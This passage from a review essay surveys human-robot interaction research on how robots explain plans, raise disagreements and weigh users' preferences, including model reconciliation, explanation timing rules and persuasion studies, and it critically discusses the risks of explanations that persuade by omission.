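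The program forces Tom to load the pallet at that point and replans the rest. The new plan takes 23.5 units, but in it Tom picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down, and Jerry delivers it later as before. It would be misleading for the robot to tell the user "your way takes 3.5 units longer", because this plan is not what the user had in mind. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect that no general method can make a planner put a required action to real use. Instead, the user can add that Tom should also deliver the pallet. In the next plan, which takes 21.5 units, Tom drives to shelf 1, scans it, goes back for the pallet and delivers it. The user's idea therefore adds 1.5 units rather than 3.5.

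The extra time is needed because Tom can't scan shelf 1 while holding a pallet. The program lists the added and removed actions but not this reason, so the user has to work it out. Yet the reason is probably the most useful thing to tell them, since they can then look for another way to get shelf 1 scanned.

*Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020) describes a way for a robot to answer why-questions without planning again. If a user asks why the robot moves east, it replies that moving east is part of the optimal plan for the shortest route and that another action can't guarantee that route. This answer would fit any optimal plan and, like Chen and colleagues' reasons for single moves, leaves out how much worse the alternative would be. Even so, 83 percent of the 88 participants liked being able to ask such questions, so whether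 users like an answer is weak evidence of how much they learned from it.

### Impossible, worse, or at least as good

A planner's failure to find a plan doesn't prove that the user's proposal is impossible. This problem is most serious in hybrid systems, where a robot's separate actions combine with quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge or the temperature of soup, because no procedure can decide for every such problem whether a plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) therefore combines replanning with bounded reachability analysis, which examines what the system could reach within a fixed limit. If the goal is out of reach, the robot can tell the user that the proposal won't work within that limit. Otherwise, after a failed search, the robot should say only that it couldn't find a plan.

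It also helps to know which requirements clash. Sarwar looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of requirements that can't all be met together but could be if any one were dropped. Suppose the soup is at 70 degrees when the arm fills the bowl, and cools by one degree every 10 seconds. The user wants it to arrive at 60 degrees or more, wants the slow carry, and wants the arm to lay the table after filling the bowl. Laying the table takes 50 seconds and the slow carry takes 65, so the soup arrives after 115 seconds at 58.5 degrees. If the user gives up any one of these requirements, the arm can meet the other two. The arm names all three so that the user can decide which matters least.

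Sarwar's framework also checks whether a plan could be quicker. It sets a deadline, plans again, and keeps halving the interval that must contain the best achievable time. For a 64-second plan, it might try a 32-second deadline, then 48 seconds if that fails.

When the planner can carry out the user's proposal but the resulting plan is worse, the robot can state the gains and losses as described in the previous section. Cashmore and colleagues compare plans by a single measure, which in the warehouse is time. A user might still want Tom to carry one of the pallets because Jerry's battery is old, and could reasonably accept a delay of 1.5 units. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) compare two whole plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and the robot describes only the differences. They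 point out that the user may prefer the plan the robot ranked as worse. The robot can therefore use the same description to justify its choice or to invite the user to choose.

The user's proposal can also turn out to be as good as the original plan, or better. If the original plan is optimal, adding the user's constraint can't produce a better one, since the planner could have chosen that plan anyway. But the two can tie, and then the robot should probably follow the user, who may have had a reason that the robot's criteria leave out. On large problems, planners often stop at a good plan without proving it is the best. The user's proposal may then be better, and if so, the robot should adopt it.

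Cashmore and colleagues did not test their program on users. They recommend that researchers check whether people "gain confidence in the planner". By that measure, an explanation that made people confident in a bad plan would count as a success.

### Correcting the user's picture of the situation

Sometimes a user proposes a method because their information about the situation is outdated. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own plan and looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's information that would make this plan look best to the user too.

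Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, describe a robot in a collapsed building whose commander waits outside with the old map. The commander expects the robot to take a passage that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route runs through two stretches that the commander doesn't know are open. The robot could explain this route in three ways:

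- **Full explanation:** It reports every change to the map, including those that have nothing to do with the route.
- **Plan-only explanation:** It reports the two open stretches. This shows that the route is possible, but the commander will still think the usual passage is better.
- **Minimal complete explanation:** It reports the two open stretches and the blocked passage. These three corrections are the fewest that make the robot's route look best.

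To find the minimal set, the planner makes one correction at a time to the user's model and works out the best plan in each corrected version. It stops when the robot's plan is the best one in a corrected version.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies that tested these types of explanation. In one, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 people who had to show that each plan was workable and the best available mostly marked every difference from the current map. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimal complete explanations. Participants agreed more strongly that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with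 that of particular alternatives, much as Sukkerd and colleagues' robot does.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's route on each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. A large majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged correctly, whichever type they received. Most found the explanations helpful, and most said their trust in the robot had grown.

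Responses to the plan-only explanations suggest that participants weren't merely agreeing with the robot. On several maps, these explanations established that a route would work but not that it was the best, and participants mostly noticed this and did not call the route the best. But the results cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how well the same people would have judged without one. They also cover only true corrections, and participants didn't have to apply their own preferences because the map determined which route was best.

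Preferences matter here because the robot selects the facts that make its plan look best by its own criteria. If the route passes under an unstable ceiling and the planner gives that no weight, a minimal explanation leaves out the ceiling, even though a commander worried about losing the robot would want to know about it. The explanation would persuade by omission, although every statement in it would be true.

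Minimal explanations can also undermine one another over time, because a correction that makes today's plan look right may make yesterday's look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues define a variant that stays valid whatever the robot explains later, but it requires the robot to reveal somewhat more. They did not test it, although a household robot that explains itself every day would probably need it.

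### Doing what the user expects instead

Explaining takes time and attention, and the robot can avoid some of it by acting closer to what the user expects. Chakraborti and colleagues weigh the two costs with a planner that chooses the plan π and the set of corrections E to minimise

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

Here |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the plan's cost to the robot, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The plan must also look best to the user once they have heard the corrections. The designer sets α, the number of corrections the robot would make to avoid one extra unit of cost. At α = 0, the robot chooses the plan that needs the least explanation, while at high values it chooses its best plan and explains it.

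In the collapsed building, even the route closest to the commander's expectations needs one correction, because the usual passage is blocked. On this route the robot has to stop and clear some rubble. If clearing adds 10 units of cost, the route scores 1 + 10α. The best route scores 3, for three corrections and no extra cost. The robot therefore clears the rubble if α is below 0.2 and otherwise takes the best route. The 27-person study gives average figures for such choices:

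| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the user expects | 0 | 16 |

If these were three options for a single task, the robot would do what the user expects when α is below about 0.13, choose the compromise when α is between 0.13 and 0.5, and follow its best plan when α is higher. Doing what the user expects has almost three times the plan cost of the robot's best plan, and saves two or three short corrections. That might make sense for a Mars rover with little bandwidth, but probably not for a robot in the same room as the user.

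Chakraborti and colleagues found that participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. They attribute this to the scoring, which punished mistakes, and to the effort of checking a route. People also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, so a single α would suit neither group.

The calculation is also slow, because the planner must solve a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. In tests on two standard planning problems, the calculation took between 1 and 45 seconds when the user's model differed from the robot's in 2 places. With 10 differences, it took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half.

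A larger objection is that the formula counts only the drawbacks for the robot. When an arm carries soup the slower way because the user expects it, and doesn't say so, the user also waits longer and never learns that there was a faster way. Following expectations respects the user's preference only if the user knows the drawbacks of the preferred method. Otherwise, they might have changed their mind if the robot had told them.

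### When the robot is missing something

A user may also insist on a method because of something the robot has failed to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider an arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee from a person who guides it across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

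The arm can't tell which from the demonstrations alone. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability that someone demonstrates a path τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the path. If the attention was close to zero, the demonstrations fit any value of θᵢ equally well.

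The arm therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, after a language model has removed those that most people would consider irrelevant. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the arm compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not attend to it. The arm then says that it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from these, it assumes that the demonstrator attended closely to the named feature and little to the others.

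Twelve people tried this with a real arm. Each gave demonstrations after three kinds of request, and the researchers measured how much the arm's learned behaviour improved:

| Request | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| The arm only asks for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| The arm first shows how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| The arm names the feature it is unsure of | +0.021 |

The scale runs from the worst available path to the best, so the gain is about 2 percent of that range. The gain also depends on how the arm weights the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations alike, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than the other requests. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming a feature seems to have helped mainly by telling the arm what each demonstration was about. That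 is still a benefit, because the arm can assume that people attended to the laptop only if it has asked them to.

The request also changed what people did. Most said they had focused on the feature the arm named, whereas those who had watched the arm perform the task often misidentified the problem. But the phrase "uncertain about the distance to the laptop" was ambiguous. Some participants came closer than before to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. Five of the 12 preferred the arm to name the feature, five preferred to watch it first, and two preferred neither. Workload was about the same in all three conditions.

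The study leaves out the hardest part of a real disagreement. The researchers told participants in advance that all the features mattered, and the arm always named the right one, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a wrong guess or whether the arm can recognise someone who truly doesn't care about the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. But it could still ask only about features on its list. To learn about something like the sleeping child, the robot needs to ask an open question such as "Is there a reason you prefer that route?"

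### When a user's own preferences conflict

A user may also want things that don't fit together. Boggess and colleagues built a route planner that tries to catch this. It records four preferences: the objective (such as the shortest or safest route), which part of the route to explain, how much detail to give, and what vocabulary to use. When the user changes any of these, the system compares the new set with the old one:

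- If the objective has changed, it reports a hard conflict and asks whether the user really wants a new objective. After a yes, it plans a new route and explains it. After a no, it asks the user to correct the entry.
- If only the other preferences have changed, it reports a soft conflict and asks whether the user just wants a different explanation of the same route.
- If nothing has changed, it asks whether the user has finished.

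In the online study, 53 of the 88 participants changed their preferences at least once. Each participant worked through one example of each case, and 93 percent said they liked the conflict resolver. Participants were more satisfied with explanations tailored to their preferences than with plain descriptions of the robot's moves, but they didn't feel they understood the route any better.

This system flags a conflict only when a user changes their mind. Confirming a change before sending the robot somewhere else is sensible, but the check misses preferences that conflict from the start. Sixteen participants chose "shortest and safest path" as their objective. On the study's example map, the shortest route goes through a crowded passage and the safest one is longer, so no route is both. The system's rules would not flag this conflict, because these participants hadn't changed anything.

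*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) discusses conflicting preferences. In its example, a robot feeds a patient who can't eat unaided, and has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. Eating slowly avoids stress, to which this patient is vulnerable, but it is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece, to whom the patient wants to say something important. Eating quickly carries a low risk of swallowing problems. The robot treats each consideration as an argument that supports or attacks a pace or another argument.

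The patient ranks the arguments instead of assigning numbers, and can say that one matters more or much more than another. The system converts the ranking into scores between 0 and 1, with wider gaps for "much more", and then combines them. Each pace starts with a score of 0.5, which changes by 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²), where E is the total strength of the arguments for that pace minus the total strength of the arguments against it. The score rises when E is positive and falls when E is negative.

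If every argument starts at 0.5, the wish for time with the niece rises to 0.6 because the important news supports it. The swallowing risk counts 0.5 against eating quickly, so E is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the fast pace scores 0.505. The arguments about the slow pace cancel out, so it stays at 0.5 and the robot feeds quickly. If the patient instead ranks safety first, relaxation second and enjoyment last, the starting scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Time with the niece then reaches only 0.4, and the swallowing risk counts 0.75 against eating quickly, so E is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35. The fast pace falls to 0.45 and the slow pace rises to 0.54, so the robot feeds slowly.

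The robot could show the patient this chain of reasons, so the patient could see which one decided the matter. But the scores look more precise than they are. Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of rankings and settings, and compared three standard formulas for combining the scores. Any two formulas gave the same pace in 81 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The choice of formula could therefore change how fast the patient eats in up to a fifth of cases. A result of 0.505 against 0.5 is close enough that the robot should ask the patient.

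Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest asking for further input when two options tie. They study disagreements between people, such as a caregiver and an older adult who differ over whether to repeat a test of physical frailty. In these cases, the robot has to decide whose reasons count for more. It doesn't have to do this when a single user has conflicting wishes, because that user can say which wish matters more.

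In *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit (2026) plans to let users contest a decision by adding an argument or correcting an argument's importance. Since the scores are quick to recalculate, the robot could warn the user how a correction would affect later decisions and wait for confirmation. For example, if a patient ranks "boring" as the most important argument after one tedious lunch, the robot could warn that this would also make dinners faster. There are no user studies yet.

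A patient's priorities can also outweigh a safety risk. In one example from Civit and colleagues, the patient ranks enjoyment far above everything else, and the fast pace wins by 0.60 to 0.36 despite the swallowing risk. That may be a reasonable choice if the risk is low and the patient understands it. If a doctor considers the risk unacceptable for this patient, the robot has to treat it as a safety constraint, because preferences can outweigh a risk that is only one argument among several.

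## Deciding when to raise a disagreement

A robot that can answer "Why not do it my way?" still has to decide what to say when nobody asks. The soup arm could mention the extra spills before every meal, or it could carry the soup fast for years without mentioning them. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, give reasons against both extremes. Interruptions distract users from what they are doing, frequent queries irritate them, and people respond less to an explanation they have heard many times. A user who has learned to ignore the arm may also ignore its warning that the bowl is cracked. But when a robot's advice changes for no visible reason, people tend to disregard the advice and trust the robot less.

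Luebbers and colleagues write that a robot needn't explain a recommendation if nothing of consequence follows from it or if the user generally accepts the robot's recommendations without scrutiny. The second exception makes sense if the aim is to get people to follow advice. But if the aim is to help people make an informed choice, a user who accepts recommendations without scrutiny needs the information at least as much as one who objects.

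### Weighing an explanation against its cost

Luebbers and colleagues propose a rule based on value of information theory, which values a piece of information by how much it improves a decision. Robots usually use the theory to decide whether the answer to a question is worth bothering a person for. Under this rule, the robot uses it to decide whether to tell the person something.

Their setting is a game. A person walks through a maze digging for buried treasure, while drones with unreliable detectors fly overhead and recommend where to dig next. New readings keep changing the recommendation. The system estimates how far the new one departs from what the person has in mind, starting with the gap in expected reward:

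D = |E(R, π) − E(R̂, π̂)|

Here π is the policy the robot recommends and R is the reward as the robot understands it, so E(R, π) is what the robot expects the person to gain by following its advice. The hats mark the robot's estimates of the person's view, so E(R̂, π̂) is what the person expects to gain by doing it their own way. The system also measures the gap between the two paths:

T = Σ λ^d(s)

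The sum covers every square s that lies on one path but not the other, and d(s) is the square's distance from the person. Since λ is between 0 and 1, nearby squares count for more, which reflects earlier findings that people care most about the steps just ahead of them. The value of justifying is then

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

and the robot justifies its recommendation only if V exceeds a cost C. The designer tunes C and the four weights for each application.

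Suppose λ = 0.8, α = 5, β = 1, γ = 3, κ = 0.6 and C = 2 (all invented numbers). The person is heading three squares east, where they expect 0.5 treasures on average. A new reading makes the drones recommend a spot three squares north, where they expect 0.7, so D = 0.2. The paths have no squares in common, so T = 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 3.9. The three candidates for V are 1.0, 3.9 and 2.9. The largest, 3.9, is well above C, so the drones explain themselves.

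Now suppose both paths run five squares east, then the old one ends one square to the north and the new one ends one square to the south. Each of these end squares is about 5.1 away, so T = 2 × 0.8^5.1 ≈ 0.64. If the expected rewards differ by 0.05, the candidates are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.53. None reaches 2, so the drones change the recommendation without comment.

The rule is better at detecting surprise than at detecting what a user would lose by following a preferred method. This is because D compares what the robot expects from its way with what the user expects from theirs, and leaves out what the user's way would actually bring. If the user expects one treasure in the east, but the drones have learned that the east is empty and expect one treasure in the north, D is zero even though the user's way would miss the treasure. The path gap T may still trigger an explanation, but not if the paths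 separate only far ahead.

To inform a user's choice, a robot could compare both methods using its own best predictions and the user's priorities. If the soup arm estimates that a user considers a spill as bad as 1,200 seconds of waiting, the fast carry loses this user the equivalent of 11 seconds per meal, so a sentence that takes 5 seconds to hear is worth saying. At 900 seconds per spill, the loss is only 2 seconds, which wouldn't justify the sentence for one meal but would for a year of meals. If the user has heard the figures and still wants the fast carry, repeating them has no value until something changes, such as a fuller bowl.

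### Guessing what the user expects

The drones can't observe the person's plan, so they assume that the person still has the last recommendation in mind and would act on it as well as possible, given what the drones had told them by then. This is reasonable in a game where almost all information comes from the drones, but it fails if people notice something for themselves or never accepted the recommendation. In the online experiment described below, the average participant departed from the drones' advice on 15 to 29 percent of moves, depending on the group. A preferred method usually comes from the user, so the soup arm would do better to start from what the user asked for.

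A robot that guesses wrongly what a user thinks can interrupt someone who already agrees with it, or stay silent while someone is baffled. Wachowiak's *When, What, and How to Explain?* looks for more direct evidence of confusion and its source in cues such as eye gaze. These cues could reveal that a user is puzzled by the robot, but they would probably miss a user who is confidently wrong about the risk, because that person has no reason to look confused.

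To test their timing rule, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three 21-turn games to 10 graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. At each point where a justification could appear, the video paused and the students rated how useful one would be, from 1 to 5:

| Timing | Justifications per game | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
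| When the rule triggers one | 5 | 4.16 |

The regular schedule used as many justifications as the rule, so the difference between 2.74 and 4.16 must come from choosing better moments rather than from talking less. But the students were experts watching someone else's game, and they judged whether an explanation would be useful. The study didn't measure whether anyone played better or began to ignore the drones.

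### Four ways to justify a recommendation

The same researchers also compared what the drones might say at these moments. An environment-based justification describes the facts behind a recommendation, and a policy-based one describes the results of following it. For a proposed wind turbine, the facts would be the wind speeds at each site, and the results would be the power each site would produce in a year. A justification can also be local, concerning the next goal, or global, concerning the whole task. All four versions contrast the new recommendation with the old one:

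| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | The chance of treasure at the old and new spots, before and after the latest readings | The same chances on a heat map of the entire maze |
| Policy-based | The average number of moves to the next treasure on each path | The average number of treasures found overall on each path |

In the online experiment, 104 people on Mechanical Turk played two rounds of the game. Each round hid 25 treasures in a maze of 18 by 27 squares and lasted 60 turns, and participants earned 5 cents per treasure on top of a $3 fee. Each person saw one type of justification or none, and the timing rule chose the moments. The researchers excluded 13 people who found no treasure or were repeatedly inactive, which left 91, and analysed the questionnaires of 80. Results differed more between policy-based and environment-based justifications than between local and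 global ones:

| | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns when the rule triggered | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| How interpretable the justifications were (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

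People who heard about results followed the drones more, decided faster and found more treasure. But they trusted the drones less than people who saw the underlying facts, and found the justifications less informative. So people can comply with a robot more while trusting it less, and a researcher who measured only one of the two would misjudge the other. On the turns when the rule triggered, policy-based justifications did not produce significantly more compliance than no justification. Most of their advantage came on the other turns, as if people had learned from them to follow the drones in general.

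The experiment doesn't show whether the policy-based group chose better or only obeyed a competent adviser. The drones gave good advice, and people who complied more found more treasure (a correlation of 0.77). Luebbers and colleagues designed the justifications to persuade, and note that the policy-based ones leave little room to question the robot's accuracy. They warn that the same people would likely have done significantly worse with poor advice.

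This raises a doubt about the explanations recommended so far, since "25 seconds faster, 3 more spills in 100" also describes results. But the treasure game has only one measure, the amount of treasure, so players have no trade-offs to weigh. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants had several quality attributes to consider and their own priorities, and they used the robot's figures to reject three quarters of its bad routes. A description of results probably leaves users more room to think when it includes what they would give up.

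Luebbers and colleagues recommend policy-based justifications when the robot is much more competent than the person or time is short, and environment-based ones when the person has expertise that the robot lacks. In their prototype for augmented-reality glasses, a drone chooses between the two based on its own confidence. But a drone with a faulty model may still be confident, and would then give policy-based justifications, which discourage people from checking.

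### When people want to hear from a robot

Surprise is the best-documented reason for a robot to speak up. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot that behaves oddly. In one scenario, the user asks it to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it drives to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 percent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Their regression implies that about 42 percent of people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation, compared with about 89 percent of those at the midpoint of the scale. However, the 120 answers came from only 33 people, and the interval is probably too narrow if the analysis treated them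 as independent.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a simpler timing rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of actions that the user expects to follow it. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it explains each surprise only once. It can keep separate lists for different people, so a housemate who didn't hear the order gets an explanation that the person who gave it doesn't need. The robot can't detect when someone wasn't listening or has forgotten. More importantly, a user who has ordered the fast carry expects it, so under this rule the arm would explain a slow carry but never mention the risk of a fast one.

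Surprise is only one of the reasons people want a robot to explain itself. For *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos covered errors, inability, uncertainty, broken social norms, unforeseen circumstances, inefficient behaviour such as a roundabout path, and ordinary success. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. Other responses, such as apologizing or asking for help, suited far fewer situations. A robot that carries out an inefficient request may look inefficient to anyone who didn't hear the request, so it may need to explain itself to bystanders as well.

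People also want reasons when a robot fails to do as they ask. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a video of a robot that couldn't hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach. They wanted an explanation in all six versions of the video. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm or giving a reason, they thought it was unwilling to comply and wanted to know why it had disobeyed them.

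A robot could instead decide when to speak based on risk. *If It's Safe, Don't Ask* (Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues, 2026) proposes in its title that robots should involve users in risky behaviour to decrease frustration. In *REX* (2024), a study of how robots should repair their own failures, participants expected the robot to go ahead if the consequences were minor, but wanted it to notify them, explain, and let them decide on the next step if it detected a safety risk. One participant wanted it to stop even if that made it less efficient, saying "Better safe than sorry." Participants in Yang and colleagues' survey also wanted the most control over risky chores.

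With a risk rule, the arm would mention the spills even though the user expects the fast carry. But someone has to decide what counts as safe. Soup on a tiled floor is too minor to mention to one user but could make another fall. A robot could reasonably ask about such a risk once and then use the answer to decide whether to raise it again.

### The questions people ask

For a fuller picture of what users want to know, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant saw several household scenarios from a pool of 15 videos and 7 written reports. For each one, they wrote four questions that the robot should be able to answer and rated how important each was. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories, including these:

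| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| What it can do | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |

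A second person re-sorted 96 of the questions and agreed on 79 percent.

Participants asked few questions about potential problems, such as hypothetical questions and questions about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly, but they rated these the most important on average. Why-questions had the second-lowest importance of the 12 categories. Most of the scenarios showed a robot doing its job successfully, the one situation where people in the 2024 video study had cared less about reasons, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Nobody in the scenarios had asked the robot to use a method that it thought was worse. Only 33 questions were about why the robot hadn't taken a particular alternative, and one of them suggests that users may resent a robot that acts without consulting them: "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?"

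The importance ratings suggest that a robot that has to raise a disagreement should start with what could go wrong and how it would cope. Saying "If it spills, I can't clean the floor" may be more useful than explaining why the arm recommends going slowly.

### Before, during or on request

A warning before the robot acts leaves the user free to choose something else. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, tested early and late explanations of failures with 186 people, who watched videos of a robot fetching screws for a gearbox kit. A reactive robot explained a failed action afterwards. A proactive one kept checking the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether the screw bin was still in place, and spoke as soon as one of them failed. A third version only announced that it couldn't complete the task. Participants then picked the cause of the failure from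 a list, and the figures show how many were right:

| Cause | No reason given | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The parts tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 participants chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and 7 the bare announcement. Trust was also highest for the proactive explanation (4.47 out of 7), followed by the reactive one (4.08) and the bare announcement (3.66).

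Timing explains only part of this, because the proactive robot also gave a deeper reason. It could report which assumption had failed, while the reactive robot could report only that it hadn't detected a screw. When the bin was empty, 52 percent of people who heard the reactive explanation wrongly concluded that it held screws the robot couldn't detect. The explanation was true but too shallow, and it pointed half of them to the wrong remedy. Across all three failures, people who heard the reactive explanations were nearly as confident in their answers as those who heard the proactive ones (5.72 against 6.00 out of 7).

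A robot can also spread its explanation over the task. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that does this through model reconciliation, by correcting the user's information. The robot gives each correction shortly before the first action that would otherwise look wrong. One version of the method ensures that later corrections don't cast doubt on earlier actions. Another considers only the next action, assuming that busy people don't reconsider earlier ones. The third allows for users who consider several plans equally good, and the robot explains itself only if its actions fit none of those plans.

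In the experiment, 150 people supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles to keep them busy. The researchers hadn't told them that the rover had limited storage and that its camera needed calibrating, so some sensible actions looked odd. Participants judged which of 30 actions were questionable, and only 2 were, because the researchers had inserted them at random:

| How the rover explained | Actions questioned | Accuracy |
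|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 7.3 | 80% |
| Parts at evenly spaced times | 8.8 | 75% |
| Parts when needed (three versions) | 4.9 to 5.3 | 85 to 87% |

Participants also reported less workload when they received each part of the explanation as needed. Splitting the explanation without regard to the actions was worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit depends on giving each part when it becomes relevant.

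This evidence has a serious gap because the researchers analysed only the 94 people who caught both inserted actions and discarded the rest as invalid. That excluded anyone whom the explanations had led to accept a bad action. The study shows that well-timed explanations reduce needless objections, but it can't show whether they also make people miss real faults.

Once the user has accepted a plan, the arm can spread out its reasons for the individual steps. When the user is choosing between methods, the arm should give the comparison before it starts, because a user who first hears about the spills when the bowl is halfway across the room has little choice left. The details can wait until later.

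The robot can also wait for the user to ask, which spares the possibly many people who don't want an explanation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiou and colleagues that compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task. They conclude from it that well-timed explanations improve team performance. People may also want only a short exchange. According to *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, participants in earlier work liked concise summaries and wanted the robot to answer only a few follow-up questions.

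Users can't ask about a danger they haven't thought of, and the people who most need a warning may be the least likely to ask for one. In the question dataset, novices asked relatively more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people with more robot experience were more likely to ask how it would handle difficult situations. A robot that waits for questions would therefore tend to tell experienced users about risks and leave novices uninformed.

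## Giving an order, an assurance or a reason

A robot raising a disagreement can tell the user what to do, assure them that it knows best, or give them a reason. The soup arm might say "Let's carry it slowly", "I know the best way to carry soup" or "The bowl is full to the brim". Only the last gives the user any information about the soup. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) tested all three approaches on people carrying a table with a robot. The order, which gave no reason, persuaded the most people.

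### A robot that estimates whether its partner will give in

The robot, HERB, and a person have to get a table out of a room. HERB's camera faces forward, so HERB can see the exit and avoid collisions if they turn the table until HERB faces the door. If they turn it the other way, HERB has its back to the door. A person who doesn't know about the camera may well prefer the second way. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move until one of them gives in.

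HERB could simply insist. But in the group's earlier experiments, several participants wanted to do the task their own way, and when the robot never adapted they lost trust in it and were reluctant to work with it again. The researchers therefore gave HERB a model of its partner with two hidden probabilities:

- **Adaptability (α)** is the chance that the person switches to HERB's direction after the two have turned the table against each other.
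- **Compliance (c)** is the chance that the person switches after a spoken command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise."

The two probabilities can differ a lot, because a person may mistake a stuck table for a malfunction but can hardly misunderstand a spoken request. HERB can't observe either probability, so it considers five possible values for each (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and revises how likely each value is after every turn. The starting estimates come from a preliminary study, in which the researchers divided the number of times each person switched by the number of disagreements or commands. Most people switched as soon as they heard a command.

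Suppose HERB starts with the estimates in the second column below (these numbers are invented). The two disagree once, and then the person turns the table the same way again. A person with adaptability α insists like this with probability 1 − α, so HERB multiplies each estimate by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| α | Estimate before | Chance of insisting | Product | Estimate after |
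|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average α falls from 0.60 to 0.22. HERB hasn't spoken yet, so it has learned nothing about c. Suppose its average estimate of c is 0.85.

HERB now has to push again, speak or give way. The researchers set a reward of 20 for leaving with HERB facing the door and 15 for leaving the other way, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. If HERB plans to make one more attempt and then give way, its options are worth

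- give way now: 15
- push again: 0.9 × (0.22 × 20 + 0.78 × 15) ≈ 14.5
- give a command: 0.9 × (0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 15) ≈ 17.3

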